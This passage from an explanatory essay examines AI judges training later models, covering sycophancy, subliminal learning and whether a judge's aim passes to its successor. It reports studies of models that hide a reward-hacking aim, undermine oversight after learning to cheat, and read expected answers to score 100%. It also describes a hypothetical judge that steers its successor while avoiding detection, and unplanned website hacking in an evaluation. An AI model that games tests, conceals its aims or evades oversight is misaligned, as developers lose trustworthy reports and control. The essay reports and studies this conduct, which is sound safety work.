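Nearly all of these experiments used small models. Rentschler and Roberts trained one with 4 billion parameters, Zhou's largest had 14 billion, and most of He and colleagues' results come from one with 1.7 billion. Using a larger model doesn't remove the risk, though it may well change how long a run lasts before it collapses. Today's leading models would make few errors on the same problems, which by Zhou's formula leaves little room for deception, but developers train them on problems that are hard for them, where the room for error is large again.

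Majority voting is harder to apply to values than to mathematics. It works in mathematics partly because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, while correct solutions lead to the same number. Moral errors don't necessarily vary in this way. If a model has learned from its training text to flatter people, most of its attempts will flatter, and a flattering answer will win the vote.

Sharpening can also do harm when no answer is wrong. If thoughtful people split 60 to 40 on whether a friend should be told an unwelcome truth, and a model's answers split the same way, two updates with $\beta = 0.5$ would make the model give the majority view 99% of the time. Dropping the less frequent answers does no harm on a mathematics problem if the most frequent one is correct, but on a contested question it removes a view that many people hold and makes the model look more certain than the subject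 allows.

Some results outside mathematics are encouraging. Rentschler and Roberts trained policies on problems that came with the true answer, then tested them with random answers instead. Policies rewarded for correctness tended to justify whatever answer they were shown. Another policy, whose judge was asked whether the solution followed logically from the question, avoided this and solved over 80% of the problems. In a separate experiment, adding a reward for staying faithful to a given text raised the score on an unfamiliar test of faithfulness from 61.8% to 70.4%, but average accuracy on the original tasks fell from 62.1% to 57.0%. That training also used correct answers, so it wasn't a closed loop.

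In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied retraining in which simulated user feedback affects the next model's training data. For instance, a group that the model serves badly may use it less and so contribute fewer queries. Across three tasks, retraining on the model's own output increased what they call preference bias but decreased disparate bias, so measuring only one of them would miss the change in the other.

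Roe and colleagues' study is still the most relevant evidence on values, but it has clear limits. They measured each trait with only 12 questions, used GPT-4o-mini to score the answers and trained on small sets of single-turn conversations. They think sycophancy could plausibly grow in real products because users may keep rewarding agreeable answers. Restarting each round from the original model would probably prevent this buildup, but it wouldn't remove any sycophancy the original model already had.

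The researchers could see collapse in mathematics because they had the correct answers. A model trained on its own value judgments could show rising rewards, greater consistency and more confident verdicts whether its values had improved or worsened. Value judgments have no exact counterpart to the 1% of true answers that stabilised Rentschler and Roberts's training. A developer could use cases on which almost everyone agrees, such as not helping a user to defraud a relative, but no experiment has tested whether these would keep a model's judgment sound on difficult cases.

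## If the judge itself has the wrong aims

When nobody has the correct answers, a judge can also favour something nobody asked for. For example, two judges might each give the wrong verdict on one in ten answers about warfarin. The first misses warnings about bleeding when the wording is unusual. The second recognises the warnings but gives extra marks to answers that invite the patient to keep chatting. Only the second is a *misaligned judge*, because its verdicts serve an aim that its developers did not intend.

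A preference picked up in training counts as an aim, even if it is not conscious or planned. Anthropic made a similar distinction in its August 2026 risk report. According to Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company's definition of misalignment excludes honest mistakes and lack of ability. Misalignment can be coherent, meaning that it serves some goal, or incoherent, and it can arise by itself or be engineered.

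One way to tell a judge's errors from wrong aims is to check whether it could have given the right verdict. *One Bias After Another* (2026) did this with five reward models, using only questions on which a model gave its highest score to the correct answer. When the user had suggested an answer, all five showed a statistically significant tendency to favour agreement with the user, though the four newer models did much better than the oldest.

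Ignorance can't fully explain that result, since the models had scored the same questions correctly. But a user's opinion is weak evidence about the answer, and an uncertain judge might reasonably give it some weight. It is therefore hard in practice to tell a mistake from a wrong aim. Whether the wrong verdicts all err in the same direction matters most for training.

### How a slanted judge passes an agreement test

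In an invented example, a developer has 1,000 pairs of answers, each labeled with one person's choice between the two. In 900 pairs, one answer is clearly better, and the judge always picks it. In the other 100, the answers are so close that people split evenly. Exactly one answer in each of these near-ties has some trait X, such as a flattering tone, and the judge always picks that answer.

Because people split evenly on the 100 near-ties, the slanted judge matches about 50 of their recorded choices, and its overall agreement is about 95%. A fair judge that tossed a coin on every near-tie would also score about 95%, so the agreement rate doesn't distinguish the two judges. But X wins all 100 near-ties under the slanted judge and about 50 under the fair one.

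Training on such prompts can make X more common because the reward depends entirely on X. If half of the policy's answers have X, and the reward is 1 with X and 0 without it, the sharpening formula with $\beta = 0.5$ raises the share of answers with X to 88% after one update and 98% after two.

The difficulty is knowing which trait to count. A developer who suspected X could find the problem quickly by counting how often the judge picked the answer with X. A fair judge would pick it about 50 times, and almost never more than 65.

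### The case for inheritance

In a closed loop, a preference like this might pass from one judge to the next:

1. A judge has a flaw, such as a preference for trait X.
2. The flaw affects the verdicts that serve as training labels.
3. Training on those labels gives the policy the same flaw.
4. The policy, or a model built from it, becomes the next judge.

Showing that each step can happen doesn't show that the flaw survives all four. Let $b_0$ be the strength of the first judge's preference and $g$ the factor by which it changes from each judge to the next. After $n$ generations, its strength is

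$$b_n = g^n b_0$$

If $g$ is 0.5, about 3% of the preference remains after five generations. If $g$ is 1.2, the preference grows to about 2.5 times its starting strength. The traits that Roe and colleagues followed over several rounds mostly persisted or faded when models copied text, but often grew when training selected for them.

In a more alarming version of the argument, a judge with a long-term goal chooses its verdicts so that its successor ends up with the same goal. This requires much more of the judge than the simpler version, which requires only a preference and a loop that doesn't correct it. The judge would have to know that developers will use its verdicts to shape a successor, predict how those verdicts will affect that model, and avoid detection.

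### A flaw that nobody planted

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users, is a natural example of the first three steps. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a reward model learns to score answers higher when they mirror the user's views. The policy then learns to exploit this and becomes more sycophantic during training. The survey also reports that larger models, which are better at inferring what a user believes, are more sycophantic.

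The flaw entered through ordinary preference data, passed into a judge and reached the policy without anyone planning it. Replacing AI labels with similar human labels wouldn't necessarily remove it, because human raters may like agreement too. The example doesn't reach the fourth step. A model that flatters users might, as a judge, prefer flattering answers, or it might recognise flattery in other models' answers and mark it down.

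### Preferences that pass through meaningless text

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that removing every answer that visibly shows the trait may not be enough to block inheritance. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their experiment, in which a "teacher" model was told to be obsessed with cats but wrote only continuations of number sequences, such as "845, 778, 982". A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues called this *subliminal learning* and found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in the small open model Qwen2.5-7B.

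The 2026 paper's title states its sceptical conclusion. LoRA, a common training method, adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, so the effect may depend on how developers train the student. The paper covers only open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

In Cloud and colleagues' experiment, the biased model wrote the training text. A judge has a much narrower channel, since it only chooses between texts or scores them. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether a choice alone can carry a preference. A neutral copy of Qwen2.5-7B wrote five number sequences for each prompt. Another copy served as the judge, once with a neutral instruction and once with an instruction to love a particular animal. For each sequence $c$, the researchers calculated

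$$\Delta s(c) = \log p_{\text{biased}}(c) - \log p_{\text{neutral}}(c)$$

This measures how much more likely the sequence becomes when the judge has the animal instruction. The researchers labelled the sequence with the highest value as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. They trained one student on these labels and another on the reversed labels, then asked both to choose a favourite animal from a list.

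The table shows how much more the first student preferred the judge's animal than the second did. In the second round, each student wrote new sequences, the same biased judge labelled them, and training continued.

| Animal | Copying preferred text, round 1 | Round 2 | Preference optimisation, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.22 | 1.92 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | 2.26 | 3.72 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
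| Panda | 1.35 | 1.92 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

The labels carried the preference, but a second round strengthened it under one training method and weakened it under the other. The labels were also unusual because subtracting the neutral score isolates the effect of the animal instruction, which an ordinary judge's score would mix with everything else.

The effect did not appear when Magistrali and colleagues had the instructed judge write down which of two sequences it preferred, as real judges do. The student trained on the normal labels showed the stronger preference for the judge's animal on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. With no effect, these figures would be about 50%, so the difference was in the opposite direction from the one expected.

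#### From a full score to the student

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, kept the judge's full score and trained with GRPO. Their student models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, wrote lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was the student's starting model, given a preference for one animal through an instruction or training. The reward for each list was the log-probability the judge gave it. For comparison, they trained a second student with a judge that preferred a different animal.

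They approximate the effect of one update as

$$\Delta B \approx \eta \sum_i A(c_i)\,k(c_i)$$

Here $B$ measures how strongly the student favours one animal over the other, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. $A(c_i)$ is the judge's score for list $c_i$ relative to the student's other attempts, and $k(c_i)$ measures how much making that list more likely would also shift the student towards the animal. The preference passes to the student when the judge tends to give higher scores to lists with a positive $k$. This can happen even when the lists have no meaningful connection to the animal. For invented words, the judges gave higher scores to strings that shared letters with their animal's name. For numbers, each animal instruction changed which sizes of number the judge scored higher.

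Kim and Choi tested 46 combinations of student, judge, text and animal pair, and found that the student shifted towards the judge's preferred animal in 18. In two of those 18, they removed only the part of the reward on which the paired judges differed. The shift disappeared, although training changed the student about as much as before. This is strong evidence that the judge's preference caused the shift.

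The shifts were small. A shift in the middle of the range changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%. The researchers sampled actual answers for 12 combinations, and the choice of animal seemed to change in two of them, possibly by chance.

They then gave judges a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers, while the student still wrote only numbers or invented words. The preference had a detectable effect at some point during training in seven of 12 combinations. By the end, four had moved towards the judge's preference and two away from it. The student's choices between descriptions of its own manner shifted with the judge by at most one percentage point.

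Because of these reversals, a judge that tried to steer its successor this way could have the opposite effect. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any combination where the judge came from another model family, or in the 16 combinations they tried with larger judges. A model that grades its own answers is therefore more exposed to this channel than one with an outside judge.

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a related effect in models that interpret images. A teacher model with a visual preference for an animal produced numerical labels for an unrelated task. A student that started from the same model as the teacher and was trained on those labels acquired part of the preference. With animal names removed, the student's wording was also closer to the teacher's than a control student's was on 168 examples, further away on 71 and equally close on 95.

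All these experiments deliberately remove visible signs of the trait, which ordinary training doesn't do. A judge that favors flattery can give flattering answers higher scores, which can pass on far more of its preference than the size of some numbers can. Subliminal learning shows that traces of a trait may remain after the text is cleaned, but we can learn little from its small effects about how strongly a judge's preference passes on when the answers can display it openly.

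### A model trained to please reward models

Animal preferences are far simpler than an aim that affects many kinds of answer. To study such an aim, Marks and colleagues (2025) built a model that exploited supposed weaknesses in reward models and hid this. They began by planting false beliefs about what reward models prefer. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports 52 of these beliefs, including one that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. Four teams of people then tried to discover the hidden aim, as Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

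Their replication, built on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, has since served as a test for methods of finding hidden aims. *Split Personality Training* (2026) found that the model never admitted to reward hacking under a simple form of questioning. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trained an add-on that makes models report what they have learned. The add-on revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours, including one that training had not directly instilled, but never the aim of scoring well with reward models.

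The extra behaviour suggests that the model had learned something more general than a list of tricks. That makes the inheritance argument more plausible, because a general aim could affect verdicts on prompts that no test covers. The model also concealed its aim, so asking a judge about its aims may not help. But the developers had trained it to do this, and the experiments examined its answers, not its verdicts.

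### When a loophole changes the model more broadly

A misaligned judge might also develop from an ordinary mistake. If a faulty judge leaves a loophole, the policy learns to exploit it, and this may change how it behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also behaved differently elsewhere, including by attempting to undermine oversight.

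Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the broader result with Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the model on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong and gave it hints about ways to cheat. Its scores on tests for other kinds of misalignment rose in the runs where it learned to cheat, but not in the others. Another AI model did the scoring, so this measurement also depends on a judge.

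How the training prompt described cheating seemed to affect how misaligned the model became. When the prompt said that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case, the model still cheated but scored about as low on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to cheat. This method, called *inoculation prompting*, had also worked for MacDiarmid and colleagues, but Jose and Stastny note that another replication found no measurable benefit.

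They then tried to give the model the same belief in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as useful. The model then described reward hacking favourably and approved more of its own cheating answers. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

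Planting a belief made the model's ratings more approving, which is direct evidence for the second step of the inheritance argument. The higher scores are a reason for caution about fixing a judge's values by changing what it says it believes, because a model can express a belief that doesn't control what it learns next. Jose and Stastny did not use these models as judges for further training, so the experiment can't show whether a loophole in one generation leads to misaligned verdicts in the next.

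### Does the next judge inherit the aim?

The fourth step has the least evidence. The second round of the number experiment still used the original biased judge. Zhu and colleagues showed that bad verdicts can make the next judge worse, but they corrupted the verdicts at random, so there was no consistent aim for the next judge to inherit.

Magistrali and colleagues came closest in a preliminary test. Their judges were models that had picked up an animal preference from a teacher's numbers, using Cloud and colleagues' method. The judges wrote their verdicts, and no instruction mentioned an animal. A student trained on the normal labels showed the stronger preference on 58% of questions for lions and 70% for pandas, but on 0% for cats. Comparisons with a neutral control were just as mixed. An inherited preference may therefore affect later training through written verdicts, but the results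 are too inconsistent to estimate $g$ even roughly.

A stronger test would start with a naturally sycophantic judge, train a policy on its verdicts, use that policy as the next judge, and repeat for several generations. At each stage, the researchers could count how often the judge prefers the more flattering of two nearly equal answers. A second chain with a neutral first judge would show how much of any change was inherited from the first judge and how much came from training in general.

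### What Anthropic reports about models that evaluate themselves

A model can influence how developers assess it in ways other than judging answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers the model's abilities and safety tests. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical reading of the card, highlights the company's disclosure that Opus 4.6 had helped debug its own evaluation infrastructure under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged the circularity but, the critique argues, did not resolve it.

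*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a related objection about a later model, Opus 4.8. The models that evaluated it came largely from the same family, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions. The paper concludes that some verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, but it doesn't conclude that the model is unsafe.

Anthropic also assesses the risk that a model could pass on its aims to later models through training data. Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 lists poisoning the training data of future models as one of eight routes to serious harm. The safeguards it lists include constraints on how complex plans and some kinds of misalignment could spread. Anthropic's later report on Claude Mythos Preview includes the same route. A model could affect such data by giving biased verdicts, or by writing the data or the training code.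 Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its codebase.

The August 2026 report concludes that current models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Mowshowitz thinks this is probably true for now, but he finds some of the evidence weak because it comes from evaluations that a model might recognise as tests. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, which the company discovered only in a later review.

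Anthropic included a review by Claude in the report. According to Mowshowitz, the review raises a concern he also has, that a developer who knows which measurements it will use may end up optimising for them. A review by Claude can't provide independent evidence about Claude's aims, though it is mildly reassuring that the model criticised a favourable assessment of models like itself. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in earlier assessments. The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

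### The sceptical reply

As of early December 2026, no public case shows a deployed judge deliberately steering its successor. In the two closest incidents, training went wrong without a scheming judge. Mowshowitz mentions failures at OpenAI that led up to a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and also corrupted part of a training pipeline. He describes that corruption as incidental. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that it had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

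Much of the experimental evidence also comes from flaws that researchers planted. The animal preferences came from instructions or deliberate training, and the biases that Marks and colleagues used were invented. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) assembled 56 models with implanted behaviours to test detection methods. Such tests need flaws that researchers already know about, but planted flaws can't show how often ordinary training produces them. Even in the reward-hacking replication, the prompt pointed out the ways to cheat.

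These objections are strong against a judge that plans, but weaker against one with a learned preference, because sycophancy in reward models arose without anyone planting it. One of Anthropic's arguments for low risk, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that a model that wanted to cause serious harm would have to think about it a great deal and would therefore get caught at least once. This argument also applies less to a judge that favours flattery in near-ties, because it doesn't have to plan anything and so there may be no suspicious reasoning to catch.

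## Trusted labels, tests and fixed checks from outside the loop

A judge that favours flattery can still agree with people on 95% of a test set, and other AI judges may share the preference. Developers need information from outside the loop to find such a flaw. This information is expensive because a doctor, lawyer or mathematician usually has to read answers one at a time, so developers want to know how little they need.

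Trusted labels have different uses depending on where they enter the loop. Suppose doctors have graded 500 answers. A developer could train the policy on those grades, use them to measure how often the judge errs, or save them to test the finished model. The same grades can't serve all three purposes well, because a model trained on them will usually look better on them than on new answers.

### Correcting many AI verdicts with a few human ones

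Suppose a policy writes 10,000 answers and the judge passes 80% of them. People then grade a random sample of 200. In this sample, the judge wrongly passes 16% of the answers and wrongly fails 4%. Counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, the developer can correct the judge's figure:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{mean judge score} + \text{mean}(\text{human} - \text{judge})$$

The second mean covers only the labelled sample. Here it is 0.04 − 0.16, or −0.12, so the estimate is 68%. Statisticians call this method *prediction-powered inference*. The estimate is right on average no matter how bad the judge is, because the second mean measures the judge's bias and removes it.

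The remaining uncertainty comes almost entirely from the sample. The difference between human and judge is −1 in 16% of cases, +1 in 4% and 0 in the rest, which gives a variance of 0.1856. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.1856}{200}} \approx 0.031$$

or 3.1 percentage points. A developer who ignored the judge and simply averaged the 200 human grades would have a standard error of 3.3 points, so the 10,000 AI verdicts add very little. A million would add hardly more, since the first term is already close to zero. The uncorrected 80% looks far more precise, with a standard error of 0.4 points, but it is 12 points too high.

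A refined version gives the judge only partial weight. With the best weight for this example, about 0.59, the standard error falls to 2.8 points. The judge's verdicts then improve the estimate as much as about 70 extra human labels would.

The correction is useful for measuring a policy but does little for training it. It doesn't identify which of the 8,000 passes are wrong, and subtracting 12 points from every score leaves the update unchanged under methods that use only relative scores. The correction can also go out of date. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, a weak judge gave the policy more and more undeserved credit as training continued, so a correction from an early checkpoint would have been too small later.

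### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no other unbiased method can do better with the same random sample and pass-or-fail scores. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, the judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

In the example above, $\rho^2$ is 0.26 and the limit is 1.36.

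Their main result covers models that succeed at their task at least as often as the judge agrees with the true verdicts. If that agreement rate is at least 50%, $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half, so the judge can at most double the effective number of labels. The example falls outside this condition, since the judge agrees with people on 80% of answers while the policy succeeds on 68%, but the judge still multiplies the effective number of labels by well under two.

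A strong model rarely fails, so the judge's own errors can be as common as the failures it is meant to find. The table shows three possible judges of a model that succeeds 90% of the time. All three agree with the true verdict on 90% of answers.

| Judge | $\rho^2$ | Effective labels multiplied by at most |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects every bad answer and an equal number of good ones | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| Rejects half of the bad answers and an equal number of good ones | 0.20 | 1.25 |
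| Passes everything | None | 1 |

A judge's agreement rate is therefore a poor guide to how many labels it can save or whether it will rank models correctly. A judge that agrees with the truth 90% of the time could overrate one model by 10 points and underrate another by 10, so in the worst case the ranking of two models is certain only if their scores differ by more than 20 points. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to mark ten leading models on a standard knowledge test, on which it scores 79% itself, and the models' order changed considerably.

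In the experiments, pass-or-fail judges saved less than half the labels, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Judges that gave probabilities saved somewhat more, but still less than half when the model under test was stronger than the judge. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the limit is a mathematical result that doesn't depend on which models are used.

Halving the number of labels is still worthwhile when each one takes a doctor's time. The limit also loosens if the judge is much better at judging than the model is at the task. With a judge that makes a fraction $\epsilon$ as many mistakes as the model, a set of labels can be as informative as one up to $2/\epsilon$ times its size. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes, 200 labels could in principle be as informative as 4,000. Such a judge is most likely where checking an answer is much easier than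 producing one, and least likely for the newest models on the hardest tasks, where developers would most like to save labels.

A developer can also add information about the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's rates of correct and incorrect passes in the estimate and lets them differ between kinds of output. But those rates, or limits on them, must also come from labels or a defensible assumption.

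*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that correcting a judge's known bias without using trusted labels, for example by removing its preference for long answers, can make its choices worse. On a set of machine-written summaries, people tended to give longer ones higher scores, and the correction made it harder to find the best summaries. The correction also did slightly worse on a set of answers ranked by GPT-4, where the share of the true top two it recovered fell from 58% to 52%. It helped on a test set where length was unrelated to quality. A developer could not have told from the judge's scores alone whether the correction would help or hurt. Reference ratings can show this only if the raters don't share the judge's bias, and GPT-4 also rewards detail.

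### Choosing what to label

Unlike measurement, training doesn't need a random sample, so a developer can use labels where they would change the most. *When Self-Belief Misleads* tests this idea in majority-vote training, using a method called CARE. At each step, the policy answers each problem eight times, and a small classifier estimates how likely the most common answer is to be right. CARE keeps the votes rated most reliable and weights them according to this estimate. For the other problems, a second classifier predicts how much the true answer would change the training signal. CARE looks up the true answers where the predicted change is largest and drops the remaining problems.

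The distance $\lVert A - \tilde{A} \rVert$ measures the change, where $A$ lists the eight attempts' rescaled rewards under the true answer and $\tilde{A}$ lists them under the vote. Suppose five attempts give the answer 12 and three give 15. If 15 is correct, the vote rewards exactly the wrong attempts, and the distance is 5.7, the largest possible. If neither is correct, the true answer would only cancel a misleading reward, and the distance is 2.8. If 12 is correct, the distance is zero and buying the label would waste money. Labels are therefore most valuable on problems that the policy sometimes solves but usually gets wrong.

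The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests for three sizes of Qwen3 model. The training set had about 17,400 problems.

| Source of training answers | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers for all problems | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| True answers for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
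| True answers for the 20% with the largest actual change, votes for the rest | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE, with true answers for 20% | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |

With a fifth of the labels, CARE recovered between 55% and 88% of the difference between voting and full labelling. Labelling a random fifth achieved almost nothing. This is surprising because Rentschler and Roberts found that 1% of true answers kept training nearly stable. The results may differ because this experiment rescaled rewards and theirs did not, though the two loops also differ in other ways.

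CARE even beat the method in the fourth row, which used the answer key to pick problems. That method still trained on the remaining wrong votes, while CARE dropped the doubtful ones. The simpler methods also generally improved when they trained only on their labelled problems. Much of CARE's advantage seems to come from discarding bad AI verdicts, which requires no labels.

The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and the tasks were mathematics and logic puzzles with an existing answer key. "Buying" a label meant looking up the answer in that key, whereas real labels can be late, expensive or wrong.

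Labels chosen this way are also unsuitable for the correction formula. CARE picks problems on which the vote is likely to be wrong, so a developer who treated them as a random sample would greatly overestimate the error rate. The developer needs a separate random sample to measure the system.

### What still anchors two self-judging systems

Moonshot's Kimi K2 judges its own answers on subjective tasks, and its judging is regularly retrained on verifiable ones. A good deal of human input remains in what *Kimi K2* calls a closed loop. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned to judge from public and in-house preference data. Moonshot's staff wrote some of the rubrics and complex instructions, experts supplied part of the mathematics and science data, and people wrote the starting prompts for safety training. Programming tasks used human-written tests, and a separate check looked for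 answers that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction.

Skill at checking proofs and programs may well carry over to some open-ended questions. A judge that can spot a faulty inference in a proof might also notice that "take it with food" doesn't solve the bleeding risk of combining ibuprofen with warfarin. A judge seems less likely to learn from proofs how much reassurance a frightened patient wants. In July 2025, Kimi K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on a site where users vote between anonymous answers, based on more than 3,000 votes. But those votes assess the whole model, so the ranking doesn't measure what the self-critique contributed.

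DeepSeek, working on proofs, had a much firmer anchor. Final answers are easy to compare, but a proof can reach the right conclusion by invalid steps. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained a verifier, a judge that lists the faults in a proof and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample. The verifier's reward was

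$$1 - |\text{verifier's score} - \text{expert's score}|$$

The verifier can earn this reward without finding a real flaw. If an expert gives a flawed proof 0, the verifier earns full reward for also giving it 0, even if it invents the flaw it reports. The mathematicians therefore graded the verifier's written analyses too, and the researchers used these grades to train a second judge. This judge checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Once its ratings were part of the verifier's reward, the average rating it gave the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. Some of the rise may come from analyses that suit this judge, since it both supplied part of the reward and measured the improvement.

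The verifier then trained a policy to write proofs and assess its own work. When the researchers had simply asked a model to do both at once, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore gave the policy's self-assessment a share of the reward:

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}}$$

$R_{\text{proof}}$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_{\text{self}}$ is high if the policy's own score matches the verifier's and its analysis is sound. If the verifier rejects a flawed proof, the policy gets a reward of 0.24 for accurately reporting the flaw and 0 for rating the proof correct. But if the verifier misses the flaw, the policy gets 1 for rating the proof correct and only 0.76 for reporting the flaw, so the incentive to report errors depends on the verifier's accuracy.

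As the proofs became harder to check, the researchers automated the labelling. The verifier wrote several analyses of each new proof, and further AI checks examined the faults it reported. Each proof received the lowest score supported by enough confirmed analyses, or full marks if no analysis found a real fault. The system discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report good agreement with experts in quality checks but give no figure.

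Human experts returned for the final test and graded the policy's best competition proofs. They found that it had fully solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. A comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs. That comparison alone could not show whether the policy had become better at proving theorems or had merely learned what its verifier accepts.

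A fix for a reported fault is easier to trust than a finding that there are no faults. The automated labels relied on the fact that, in mathematics, confirming an alleged error takes less skill than discovering it.

### A field report on optimising against faulty tests

Developers outside the large laboratories run similar loops with far fewer safeguards. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops on commercial contracts, legal compliance and code quality. A program rewrites a model's instructions, tests the result and keeps the version that scores best. The program searches for high scores much as training does, but it doesn't change the model's parameters.

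In an early prototype, the program was meant to bring an AI judge's ratings of code, from 1 to 5, closer to human ratings. It replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote text without ratings, and the software that read it silently filled in a 3 for every quality. The average distance from the reference ratings fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system selected the version with no rubric. A constant 3 can be closer to human ratings than a lenient judge's scores. If people give three projects 2, 3 and 4, it is off by 0.67 on average, while a judge that gives them 4, 4 and 5 is off by 1.33. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the problem, although a table in the same report counts it as an automatic rejection.

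In another test, a judge compared an agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The program found that the judge gave weight to certain terms and had the agent begin every explanation with a stock passage full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

Trusted labels caused trouble too. When human feedback lacked a particular string of text, a conversion program recorded the clause as compliant, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. It mislabelled one agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses, although the reviewer had judged it correctly. The agent correctly reported the omission, the test counted this as a false alarm, and the optimising program deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. In a final test, the same mistake would have lowered the agent's score by one case,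 but inside the loop it removed a useful ability.

Some agents scored 100% on 47 contract cases by reading the expected answers, which were in saved results from earlier tests in their workspace. With the files and tools removed, the score was 68.1%. The cheating was discovered because the agents had passed a case that no sensible analysis would pass. Through an authoring mistake, it required them to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation.

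#### The checks that followed

Wahi responded by taking the final decision away from AI judges. One model diagnoses failures, another proposes edits, and a third reviews the edits, but none can apply a change. Before the review, simple rules reject an edit if it adds more than one example, makes too many changes, tells the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the required output format. The reviewing model can't overrule a rejection. After the review, the system runs the tests and undoes the edit if the score falls.

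It also sets aside some cases at the start. The models that propose and review edits never see them, and the system reads only the total score. Finally, it plants impossible cases, so that a perfect score sets off an investigation. This can reveal ways of cheating that nobody has thought of, though an agent could evade this check by deliberately failing the planted cases.

Over about 50 rounds, these checks stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of these were edits that the reviewing model had approved but that lowered the score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The reviewer evidently couldn't tell from reading an edit how it would work. In one run, the diagnosis, editing and review used only about 15,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with about 45 million for running the tests.

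Wahi also tried to improve the code judge by rewriting its rubric, but four rounds of changes to the criteria made no progress. Requiring the judge to explain itself before giving a score then raised exact agreement with the reference ratings from 42.6% to 51.9%. Across the 54 projects, that was only five more exact matches, 28 instead of 23, and only three more than the 25 under the original rubric.

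Most of the report's numbers should be read with similar caution. Wahi, the only author, ran most tests once, on models from a single family. The test sets had 9 to 100 cases. Experts had rated only 15 of the 54 code projects, and a model tuned to match their ratings rated the rest. The best evidence that an improvement carried over to unseen cases is a gain of 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases, a difference of two cases. Wahi ran no comparison without the checks, so the report can't show how much each one contributed. The report is most convincing as a record of what went wrong, since one well-documented failure is enough to prove that such a failure can happen.

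The checks would also have done little to prevent the problem with the tax clauses. Deleting the rules raised the score, and held-out cases from the same faulty conversion could contain the same error. To find it, somebody had to compare the labels with the reviewers' comments.

*Reward Engine* (2026) applies fixed checks earlier, testing the reward before any agent uses it. The system looks for counterexamples that the reward scores wrongly and repairs the reward, and each repair must still handle all the earlier counterexamples. The system then freezes the reward while agents use it. For the warfarin rubric, a counterexample might be an answer that meets every item but recommends ibuprofen with food. A frozen set of ordinary answers can reveal that the scoring has changed, but finding an error that was there from the start may take a counterexample like this one.

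### Why a check loses value once training uses it

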